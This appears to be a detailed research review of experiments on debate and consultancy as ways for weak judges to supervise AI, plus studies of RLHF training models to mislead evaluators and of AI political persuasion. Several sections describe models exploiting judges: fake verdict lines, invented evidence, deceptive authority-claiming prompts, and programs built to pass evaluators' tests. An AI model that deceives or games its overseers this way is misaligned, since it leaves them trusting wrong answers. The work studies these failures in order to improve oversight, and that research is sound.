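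The experiments don't show that refutation caused the improvement either. In the first round, neither debater has seen the other's argument, so neither can rebut it, yet the model judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell. The judges may have improved just from seeing the best evidence for each answer side by side. That would still be a reason to prefer debate to consultancy, but Irving and colleagues' theory relies on a different mechanism, in which a debater who lies loses because the opponent exposes the lie.

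### Testing the consultancy trend

Arnesen and colleagues note that the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In their own set-up, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time before they trained the judge or trained the consultants to persuade. Julian Michael, a co-author of Arnesen's, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment was "way too exploitable" by consultants.

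A win rate of 90% and an accuracy of 54% would mean that the judge accepted 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Such a judge is barely evaluating the arguments, so its low accuracy is better evidence of how trusting it was than of how consultants affect judges in general. A high win rate also mathematically limits how accurate the judge can be.

Giving the judge more chances to ask questions made consultancy more accurate. When Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds, consultants became less persuasive as the rounds went on, whichever answer they were defending. Some of the gap between debate and consultancy therefore came from stopping after three rounds.

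Khan and colleagues' trend line for consultancy includes an artificial point (50% accuracy at a 100% win rate), so its slope is a poor guide to how fast accuracy fell. But accuracy also fell when they plotted it directly against N, which does not involve that point. Their data show that persuasive consultants misled this judge. They do not show whether consultants would mislead a more sceptical judge in the same way. When Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge to be less agreeable, its accuracy showed no clear trend in either direction.

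### Selecting answers and critiques separately

In the same talk, Michael pointed out that these experiments measured the supervisor's accuracy, not whether a model's own answers improve. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied that question in 2026, again using selection instead of training. They measured the proposer's accuracy in debates where a critic attacks the proposer's solution and the proposer may write a rebuttal. They also varied how strongly they selected each role, to compare a strongly selected proposer facing an ordinary critic with one facing a strongly selected critic.

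Khan and colleagues selected each argument against a placeholder. Arcadia Alignment instead built a tree for each problem, with many solutions, many critiques of each solution and many rebuttals to each critique. The judge scored every path through the tree by estimating the probability that the solution was correct.

An invented tree shows how the selection works. The proposer writes three solutions, A, B and C, and the critic writes two critiques of each. Each entry is the judge's probability that the solution is correct.

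| Solution | Correct? | No critique | After critique 1 | After critique 2 | Ordinary critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.425 |
| C | No | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ solutions from the pool, allowing repeats, and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that the pool holds $N$ solutions and that $r$ is a solution's rank, with $r = N$ for the highest score. The probability of keeping that solution is

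$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the probability that every draw is worse than it. With three solutions and two draws, the probabilities are 5/9 for the top solution, 3/9 for the middle one and 1/9 for the bottom one.

Without a critic, the judge rates the wrong solution, C, highest. A solution picked at random would be correct 67% of the time, but best-of-2 selection lowers that to 44%, and selecting from ten draws lowers it to below 2%. This is judge hacking, although no one has trained the proposer or told it to deceive.

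An ordinary critic picks one of its two critiques at random, so each solution's score is the average of its scores under the two critiques. One critique exposes the error in solution C, so C drops to last place. Best-of-2 selection now returns a correct solution 89% of the time.

A best-of-2 critic draws two critiques and keeps the more damaging one. The more damaging critique in the pool gets a weight of 3/4 and the other gets 1/4, so C's score is $0.75 \times 0.10 + 0.25 \times 0.70 = 0.25$. All three scores go down, which makes the proposer less likely to win, but their order stays the same. The proposer should therefore choose the same solution as before, and its accuracy is still 89%.

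Stronger selection on critiques can change proposer accuracy only if it changes how the solutions rank. It can raise accuracy if only a rare critique reveals the flaw in C, or lower it if the critic finds a false but convincing attack on A. With a rebuttal round, the proposer first selects its best reply to each critique. The critic then chooses a critique, taking those replies into account, and finally the proposer chooses a solution.

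### What the critic added

Arcadia Alignment's main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning mode off, as the debater and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open-weight model, as the judge. The 28 problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs written so that the program Lean can check them). The researchers chose problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved in between 5% and 60% of attempts. For each problem, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques per solution and 20 rebuttals per critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls and cost about $500 per problem.

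On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Selecting by a weak judge's scores can therefore improve accuracy if the scores rank correct solutions above wrong ones often enough, as they did for the puzzles but not for the code.

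Adding a critic reversed the decline on the programming problems. The proposer won less often, and its selected solutions were more often correct. A critic also improved accuracy on the proofs. A rebuttal round brought further gains on the programming problems and the puzzles. On the proofs, it lowered accuracy and raised the proposer's win rate, apparently because some defences of bad proofs convinced the judge.

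Debates also use much more text than a single answer, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer got a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs. The broad pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 further problems chosen at random from those that Sonnet 4.6 solved only some of the time. Letting the judge reason before its verdict on the programming problems improved accuracy when there was no critic, but otherwise changed little.

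Selecting more damaging critiques made no measurable difference overall. The benefit came from having a critic at all. This null result is weak evidence because stronger selection puts more weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier and could have hidden a small effect in either direction.

Results varied by problem. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems. Arcadia Alignment attributes this to the critics being able to work out an example on which the code fails. On another problem, even the best critique contained no working counterexample, and selecting the most persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

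One published pair of critiques concerns a random walk on a tree with several arms of equal length. The proposer had guessed a formula for the expected number of moves to visit every point. For two arms of length one, the formula gives 6. The weaker critique also gave 6 as the expected number, described the match as a coincidence, and left the judge 59% confident in the solution. The stronger critique gave the correct number, 4, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

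Arcadia Alignment presents the stronger critique as a successful counterexample, but its arithmetic is wrong. The first move reaches one end and the second returns to the centre. Each move from the centre then has an even chance of reaching the other end, so the walk needs three more moves on average, for a total of 5. The critic correctly said that the formula fails but gave the wrong reason, and the judge didn't notice. The selection process favoured a confident miscalculation that happened to support a true conclusion. The same kind of mistake could have been just as convincing in an attack on a correct solution.

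In a follow-up analysis, one of the researchers separated two benefits of generating more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot. Selecting the most damaging of these critiques added little, except in programming debates with a rebuttal. A single critique may miss a flaw or invent one, and averaging reduces the effect of such errors. Part of the gain in these experiments may therefore come from asking the judge many times with different critiques, rather than from the contest between increasingly strong opponents that debate's designers had in mind.

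A smaller experiment with images had a similar result. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a judge must classify a picture after seeing four of its 36 squares, and a program that can see the whole picture picks the squares. The researchers varied how hard the program searched for the most persuasive choice, from picking at random to picking the best available. When the judge could not learn, harder search made the consultant's own answers less accurate on all six versions of the data, by 3.1% to 22.8%. Under debate, accuracy stayed about the same.

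Yet the best debate score was never more than 2.9% above that of a consultant who picked squares at random. The opponent protected the judge from exploitation but otherwise helped it little. When the researchers trained the judge on the squares that each protocol produced, consultancy did about as well as debate. The consultant's score had declined partly because the judge never learned how its evidence was chosen. The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments never learned this either.

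### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Khan and colleagues have defended best-of-N selection guided by the judge's own preferences as a reasonable approximation of a moderate amount of reinforcement learning. They expect real training to optimize for persuasiveness much more strongly and to produce a wider range of ratings. One of them has also said it would not be surprising if human debaters who deliberately targeted a language model judge used strategies that broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy.

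The best evidence that best-of-N approximates training comes from experiments with a single model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" scoring model to represent what people want and optimized a language model against an imperfect proxy for it. Reinforcement learning had to move the model further from its starting point than best-of-N did, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. But for a given proxy score, the gold score was similar under the two methods. If a debate judge behaves like the proxy and the correct answers like the gold standard, best-of-N should show how the judge's accuracy would change as debaters become more persuasive early in training.

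*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports a related point. In its experiments, performance grew roughly in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is how far the optimized model may move from the original. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no more improvement, because the proxy has no more information to give. The same law fitted best-of-N and policy tilting, a method that makes outputs more probable the higher they score. Both methods reweight what the model would already write, though, and neither set of experiments had an opponent.

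Arcadia Alignment gives two reasons to think its selection was strong enough to be informative. The proposer's win rate changed by more than 20 percentage points, far more than a single step of training would achieve, and judge hacking had already appeared at best-of-10. The researchers expect the direction of the relationship between win rate and accuracy to carry over to training better than the accuracy figures, but say the correspondence between selection and training is less straightforward with two players.

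One difficulty is how little pressure best-of-N can apply. A standard measure of how far selection moves a model's outputs from their original distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If no two outputs have the same score, its value for best-of-N is

$$\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The KL divergence from the original model is about 1.8 nats for best-of-16 sampling and 2.5 for best-of-32. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples for every argument. Reinforcement learning can go that far by changing the model a little at a time, so even if judges' accuracy is still rising at best-of-32, it might fall later in training.

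Best-of-N also starts afresh on every question, whereas a trained model can reuse a trick that worked on earlier ones. If a certain tone or format persuades the judge regardless of the subject, training will reinforce it thousands of times, while best-of-N will select it only when the model happens to produce it. Arcadia Alignment names such universal judge hacking as a reason its results might not predict those of training. If these tricks work equally well for true and false answers, they would weaken the proposer's incentive to be correct.

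Arcadia Alignment describes success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in reinforcement learning. Success is indeed not sufficient, but it is doubtful that it is necessary. On the programming problem where critiques did harm, selection could not supply a working counterexample because the critic had not written one. Training might teach the critic to find counterexamples, so a null result from selecting critiques is a poor reason not to train it.

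## Training debaters who are assigned a side

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a first attempt to train debaters, using reinforcement learning to reward them for convincing the judge. The debaters became more persuasive, but judge accuracy did not clearly rise or fall as they improved. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues at New York University trained a much smaller model by a different method and found that judge accuracy tended to rise with debater skill. Both experiments assigned sides, so training rewarded debaters equally for winning with a right or wrong answer.

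### Training the judge and the debaters together

Radhakrishnan's debaters were versions of the language model Claude 2 that argued about QuALITY stories the judge could not read. They trained on 1,586 questions, with another 500 held back for testing. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, because earlier models at Anthropic had struggled to engage with an opponent over several rounds.

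A debater's reward was the judge's logit for the debater's own answer minus its logit for the opponent's answer. A logit is the raw score a language model computes for each answer before converting the scores to probabilities. If the judge was 80% confident in one answer, the debater defending it received a reward of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4, and the opponent received about −1.4. Training on this reward raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and applying best-of-N to the trained debaters raised them further.

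The judge was also being trained, on the correct answers. Averaged over all the debaters, its accuracy on the test questions was 73.1% before training, 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. A second judge, which had the same training but saw only the questions and answers, stayed at about 67%. The first judge had therefore learned something about evaluating arguments, not just become better at guessing.

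But the judge was also being trained, so this improvement doesn't show how more persuasive debaters affect its accuracy. If better debaters lowered the judge's accuracy by three points while its own training raised it by eight, accuracy would still rise by five points over the run, and someone might credit the debaters. To separate the two effects, Radhakrishnan also plotted accuracy against debater skill for each version of the judge, and found no strong effect of skill in either direction. However, all the judges did much worse when a strong debater defended the wrong answer against a weak one, although the most trained judge coped best.

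Even the separate plots can't fully remove the effect of training both parties, because the debaters trained against a judge that was also learning. If a trick fooled the judge on a training question, the judge learned from the answer key not to fall for it again, and the debaters were no longer rewarded for using it. If the judge had never improved, the same debaters might have learned to rely on the trick. A developer training on questions that nobody can answer would have no answer key for correcting the judge. Radhakrishnan proposed a better test, in which the judge trains on questions with known answers and then stays fixed while the debaters train on a new task. More recent work such as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also keeps the judge fixed.

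These two findings explain why later papers describe the experiment so differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls the results promising, and the judge did improve. Arnesen and colleagues count the experiment as a failure to find the upward trend, because the debaters' skill made no clear difference.

### A judge that does not defer to consultants

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge first and then kept it fixed. They started with GPT-4-Turbo, which tended to be overconfident and to agree with whoever was speaking. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

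The judge learned to reproduce the verdicts and confidence of the human judges in those experiments. About one in ten of the human verdicts was wrong, but they included a level of confidence, which an answer key would not. The researchers planned to use the judge's confidence as the reward, so they wanted it to be right about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident. They got the most reliable figures from the probability the judge assigned to each debater's name, rather than the percentage it wrote down.

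The same group had earlier found two simple tricks that each raised the original model's error rate as a judge by ten percentage points. A debater with the wrong answer could add a line repeating the question along with that answer, or end its speech with a fake verdict in the judge's format. Neither trick worked on an early version of the fine-tuned judge. If the judge had not been fine-tuned, the debaters might have learned little more from training than to append such lines.

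For consultancy, the instructions told the judge that half of all consultants defend a wrong answer. They also told it to consider what was missing, and to reject an answer if a consultant who was right would probably have had stronger arguments.

### Scoring a speech by what follows it

The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, modified to read texts as long as the QuALITY stories. The researchers first trained the model to imitate 2,574 debate speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo, with the GPT-4-Turbo speeches chosen by best-of-32. They then began rewarding it for winning.

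The scored pairs of speeches came from branching rollouts. One debater, the target, writes two opening speeches, and its opponent, a copy of the same model, writes one. This gives two versions of the first round. In each version, the target again writes two speeches and the opponent writes one, which gives four complete debates. The judge reads each debate separately.

Suppose the judge ends up 90% and 70% confident in the target's answer in the two debates that follow the first opening, and 70% and 50% confident in the two that follow the second. The first opening scores 0.8, the average of its two debates, and the second scores 0.6. A closing speech appears in only one debate, so its score is the judge's confidence at the end of it. The four debates produce one pair of openings and two pairs of closings.

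Unlike in Khan and colleagues' selection, an opening scores well only if the debate still goes well after a real opponent has spoken.

Arnesen and colleagues branched one debate for each side of 1,252 questions, which gave 7,512 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs and used the improved model to generate another 7,512. They then trained on both sets, starting again from the model that had only been trained to imitate speeches.

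### The loss function

Ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) knows which speech in a pair is better but not by how much. The researchers had the judge's confidence for every debate, so they changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, to use it:

$$\mathcal{L} = H\big(P,\,P_\theta\big) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

$$P = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[\,r(y_0) - r(y_1)\,]\big)$$

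$$P_\theta = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is everything the debater has read so far, including the story and its assigned answer, and $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two speeches, with scores $r(y_0)$ and $r(y_1)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. $P$ is the target for how strongly the model should prefer the first speech.

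$P_\theta$ measures how strongly the model in training actually prefers the first speech to the second. The model assigns a speech $y$ probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and before this training it assigned $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. $P_\theta$ rises above one half if training has made the first speech more likely relative to the second. The cross-entropy $H$ is smallest when $P_\theta$ equals $P$.

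The other symbols are settings. A larger $\gamma$ makes differences in the judge's confidence count for more, and the researchers used 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. A larger $\beta$, which they set to 0.5, keeps the model closer to where it started. The last term, with $\alpha = 0.005$, slightly favours the better speech, $y_w$. The paper's formula has this term as $+\alpha\pi_\theta(y_w)$, which would make the better speech less likely, but its description matches the usual form shown above.

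For the two openings that scored 0.8 and 0.6, the target is $\sigma(7 \times 0.2)$, or about 80%. Ignoring the small last term, the model reaches this target when its odds of writing the first opening instead of the second have risen by a factor of $e^{1.4/0.5}$, about 16. If the scores were 0.61 and 0.59, the target would be 53% and the factor only 1.3. Ordinary DPO would treat both pairs alike and keep raising the odds of the higher-scoring opening, even though the 0.02 difference in the second pair might be noise.

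The researchers also tried using the logarithm or the logit of the judge's confidence as the score, but debaters trained on plain confidence beat those trained on either. On the logit scale, which Radhakrishnan's reward used, raising the judge from 90% to 99% is worth slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. With plain confidence, the rise from 90% to 99% is worth less than a quarter as much as the rise from 50% to 90%, so the model gains most by winning over an undecided judge.

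### More skilful debaters and a more accurate judge

Arnesen and colleagues then tested copies of the debater saved at different points in training, using 433 new questions. The copy trained only to imitate speeches won 31% of its matches against the average debater in the set, and the fully trained copy won 67%. The fully trained copy won 82.5% of its direct matches against the imitation-only copy.

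In self-play, the same judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the one that had only imitated speeches. This was the first evidence that the upward trend Khan and colleagues found with best-of-N could also hold when debaters are trained.

Judge accuracy rose by four points, which means the truth advantage grew by eight. That gain is small compared with the improvement in persuasiveness. The trained debater beats its former self in 82.5% of matches, but most of its added skill cancels out when it faces an equally trained copy, because the skill helps the wrong side nearly as much as the right one. The win rates also look more dramatic than they would under a different scoring rule. Each match consisted of two debates with the sides swapped, and the debater that earned the higher average confidence from the judge won. Swapping the sides removes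 the advantage of having the right answer, so a modest difference in skill can decide most matches.

The paper gives a p-value below one in a million for the four-point gain, which is about 17 of the 433 questions. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, a simple test on one verdict per question would give a p-value of around one in 100,000. The calculation must therefore use more information, perhaps repeated debates on the same questions. Repeating debates makes it more certain that the judge improved on these questions, but provides less evidence about whether it would improve on others.

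Judge accuracy rose with debater skill on both easy and hard questions. To sort the questions, the researchers asked the debater that had only been trained to imitate speeches which answer it would prefer to defend. It chose the right one for 66% of the questions, which they called easy, and they called the rest hard. The rise in both groups is mildly encouraging for the idea that honesty could become the best strategy on most questions, but groups this large could still contain many questions that the wrong side usually wins.

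### What flat accuracy means for a consultant

Training a consultant in the same way also raised its win rate, the share of cases in which the judge believed it, from 36% to 50% (the paper gives 52% elsewhere). The judge's accuracy showed no trend during training and averaged 68%.

Those two figures are enough to work out what happened to right and wrong answers separately. If $w$ is the consultant's win rate and $a$ is judge accuracy, the judge accepts right answers with probability $a + w - 1/2$ and wrong answers with probability $w - a + 1/2$. Treating accuracy as constant at 68% gives these results:

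| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant's win rate | 36% | 50% |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 54% | 68% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 18% | 32% |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 75% | 68% |

The judge became 14 percentage points more likely to accept the consultant's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. This corrected some of the judge's excessive doubt about right answers, but the judge also accepted nearly twice as many wrong ones. Overall accuracy doesn't show this change because the two effects offset each other. The change would matter to a developer who used only the answers the judge accepted, since those answers became less reliable.

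The ceiling on judge accuracy when consultants win most of the time doesn't explain the flat trend, because these consultants never won much more than half the time. At a 50% win rate, a judge could in principle be right in every case. In this respect the experiment is a fairer test of consultancy than Khan and colleagues' was. But it also covers a narrower range of win rates, since their strongest consultants won more than 90% of the time.

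Part of the consultant's gain may have come from style. The judge had learned from transcripts in which the consultants were people or GPT-4-Turbo, and Arnesen and colleagues suspect that it was at first less likely to accept the small model's arguments because they were less skilful or just sounded different. Learning to sound more familiar would help a consultant equally whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, which is the pattern in the table.

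### Hearing both sides without a debate

Unlike in a debate, the judge in an ordinary consultancy hears only one side, cannot compare two arguments directly, and reads no rebuttals. The researchers call this version single consultancy. To separate these differences, they added two other kinds of consultancy that use the same trained consultant and change only how the judge sees its arguments.

In ensembled consultancy, one copy of the consultant argues for each answer. The judge reads the two separately, and the researchers average its two estimates of how likely the right answer is. Averaging cancels out a general tendency to believe or disbelieve consultants. Suppose the judge is 80% convinced by the consultant arguing for the right answer and 70% convinced by the one arguing for the wrong answer. In single consultancy, where the judge reads only one consultant, it would believe either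 one and be right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, its estimates for the right answer are 80% and 30%, which average to 55%, so the combined verdict is correct.

In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches in one transcript. Neither consultant has seen what the other wrote, so they cannot reply to each other. The table shows the judge's accuracy across all stages of training:

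| Protocol | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beats single consultancy by nine points. Getting an argument for each answer accounts for four of those points, and being able to compare the arguments side by side accounts for three. The other two come from everything else that distinguishes a debate, mostly on the hard questions, where debate leads double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easy ones.

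Refutation probably doesn't explain even the last two points. The researchers also trained models to give just one speech each, with no chance to reply, and the judge was as accurate with these debates as with the longer ones. A published transcript from the fully trained debater suggests why. The debate is about whether a family in a story is travelling for missionary work or for money. Both second speeches begin by accusing the opponent, in almost identical phrasing, of misinterpreting a character's words. These look like rebuttals, but a judge who can't read the story has little way of telling which accusation is fair.

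The single-speech models also show where the remaining difference might come from. With one speech each, a debate and a double consultancy look identical to the judge and differ only in how the models were trained. A debater's reward depended on how its speech compared with an opposing one, while a consultant's depended only on how convincing its speech was alone. The judge was equally accurate with both at the start. In the second half of training, it was more accurate with every saved debater than with any of the saved consultants, although the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. The opponent therefore seems to have helped mainly by changing which speeches were rewarded in training, rather than by exposing lies during the debate.

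That is an advantage of debate, but Irving and colleagues' theory relies on a different one. Better models may learn to expose lies, though this experiment doesn't show that they will.

Debate's advantage over double consultancy is also less consistent than the table suggests. In earlier single-speech runs, the same group compared 16 debaters of different strengths, built from larger models by various methods, including best-of-N. Judge accuracy rose with debater skill at almost the same rate under both protocols, and overall accuracy was the same. In the later single-speech runs, judge accuracy again rose slightly with consultant skill, though this could easily have been noise. The finding that consultants become more persuasive without making the judge more accurate comes from the two-speech version and might not hold in a different setup.

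### Quotes, repetition and a second judge

The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training. The consultant's use of quotes fell by 70%, though this varied so much that the decline is barely statistically significant. By the end of training, 98% of the material the consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, even though it had been told to present something new.

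Better evidence is a plausible reason for the judge's improvement, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments. An unsupported claim also looks weaker beside a well-supported one, but a consultant's claims face no such comparison. If repeating a point makes true and false answers equally more convincing, the consultant can win more often without giving the judge any more information.

Arnesen and colleagues also used an untrained GPT-4o as a second judge of the same models. For debaters, the win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, so the versions that did well with one judge also did well with the other. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. The researchers conclude that debaters learned broadly useful ways of arguing, while consultants learned what worked on one particular judge.

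The high correlation for debaters is good evidence that they hadn't merely learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against. However, both judges came from OpenAI and may share biases, and agreement between them doesn't mean that the winning arguments were true. The consultants' correlation is harder to interpret. The saved consultants differed less in win rate than the debaters did, and random errors reduce a correlation more when there is less real variation. An untrained judge may also believe nearly every consultant, which would hide the differences between them.

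### How far one result can go

The debaters in this experiment were much weaker models than their judge, and their only advantage was that they could read the story. An eight-billion-parameter model was unlikely to construct an argument that GPT-4-Turbo could not follow. Arnesen and colleagues say that stronger models might learn to make obfuscated arguments, and that giving debaters a text the judge cannot read may be a poor substitute for a gap in reasoning ability between them.

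The debaters also had only two rounds of preference learning, which optimizes them less strongly to persuade the judge than a long reinforcement learning run would. All the questions were about short stories, the kind of task on which debate had already appeared to work best.

Assigning sides guarantees that one debater has the right answer, which makes the judge's task easier than it would be in practice. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that a model in training may offer two wrong answers, and that researchers have done little work on how to choose between them so that training improves the model. He also expects debate to need as much investment in human feedback as companies already put into RLHF before it gives competitive results.

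No one appears to have repeated the experiment. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, reviews the research on training with debate and lists two other studies, both of which let a model argue for its own answer. One of the researchers behind *When does debate help a weak judge* wrote in a 2026 discussion that reinforcement learning with assigned sides was still one of the group's goals.

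*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication, but it changes the debaters' instructions instead of their weights. The researchers began with 35 short prompts telling a debater how to argue, for example by using logic, claiming authority or appealing to emotion. Debaters using these prompts competed in tournaments about QuALITY stories. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the less successful half of the prompts and had a language model write variations on the rest, for 20 generations. The debaters and judges were all Qwen 2.5 models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

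In one run with the smallest model, the correlation between a prompt's Elo rating and the judge's accuracy was 0.89. This agrees with the upward trend, but the run used only ten questions. It also included prompts that the researchers had deliberately bred to argue badly, and comparing incompetent debaters with competent ones will produce a strong correlation even if Elo and accuracy are unrelated among the competent ones. The run did not include consultancy for comparison.

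Reedi and colleagues also ran a version in which pairs of prompts scored points for helping the judge find the right answer. Prompts selected for winning often did as well or better on new questions, although the largest differences between the two versions came from runs with only three training questions. This suggests that rewarding persuasion needn't reduce accuracy, at least with little data. Yet in a larger run of 100 questions, prompts based on deception overtook those based on logic in the last two generations. In a published example of how they evolved, the deceptive prompts told the debater to pose as the leading authority and claim a broad consensus. These tactics work equally well for any answer, and 20 generations may have been too few to show how they would affect the judge.

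Guan and Hou (2026) did use reinforcement learning on QuALITY in *When Debate Fails*, but with prover-estimator debate and models of one to eight billion parameters. They saw no reliable improvement, and their smallest prover hardly changed during training. If training doesn't make a debater more persuasive, the experiment can't show how persuasiveness affects a judge, so their result neither supports nor contradicts the four-point gain.

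## Training a single model to persuade

Khan and colleagues found that their judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. When Arnesen and colleagues trained their consultants, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same. In both experiments, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which ordinary training doesn't require. Researchers outside the debate literature have tested whether a model that chooses its own answers also learns to mislead.

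### More approval without more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models to win approval, then tested whether people could still tell the models' right answers from their wrong ones. On QuALITY stories, the model chose one of two answers to a question about the story and wrote an argument for it. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, it wrote a program.

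Asking people to rate every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the stories, they used two reward models, which predict human ratings. One imitated the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study showed that people usually check programs with two or three simple tests.

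People then evaluated answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could look at the passage, although it was far too long to read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The models' correctness barely changed, but these figures did:

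| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitated judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the error rate rose much more than approval did. If about half the model's answers were right both before and after training, evaluators must have become about 22 points more likely to accept a wrong answer and 10 points less likely to accept a right one. An evaluator who was unsure counted as rejecting the answer. This is worse than the result for Arnesen and colleagues' consultant, which became more convincing by the same amount whether it was right or wrong. In the other two rows, evaluators accepted right answers about as often after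 training as before.

After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the evaluators' tests. Reduced effort doesn't explain why evaluators did worse, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

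Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of approval. These models became more accurate, and evaluators accepted their wrong answers far less often than those of the models trained for approval. On the stories, evaluators often found the explanations from the models trained for correctness unconvincing and said they were unsure. The harm therefore came from rewarding approval, not from reinforcement learning itself.

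### A model that could not read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the story experiments gave the model little chance of answering correctly. The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same answer, A or B, about 98% of the time.

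They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the general reward model the full story. Correctness rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, correctness stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the story.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that hiding the story from the reward model is realistic because people can't check long documents either, and that popular training software often shortens texts. The first point is reasonable, since the judges in debate experiments also couldn't read the story. But those judges had verified quotes, and their debaters and consultants had read the story, whereas a model that hasn't read it can only guess and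 then defend its guess.

The critique leaves open whether training made the model misleading. Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluations. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at defending its wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues also found shortened problems in the programming experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect there. The programming result is therefore the stronger evidence that training a model for approval can make it mislead people.

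### Persuasion and factual accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the largest study of persuasion by language models, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The participants had no right answer to find. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved people's opinions on a 100-point scale, then used a model to fact-check about 467,000 of the claims the 19 models had made. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

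Researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. The first fine-tuned open-weight models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made no significant difference to persuasiveness and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points. The second was a form of best-of-N, in which a reward model trained on 56,000 conversations chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. On the open-weight models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

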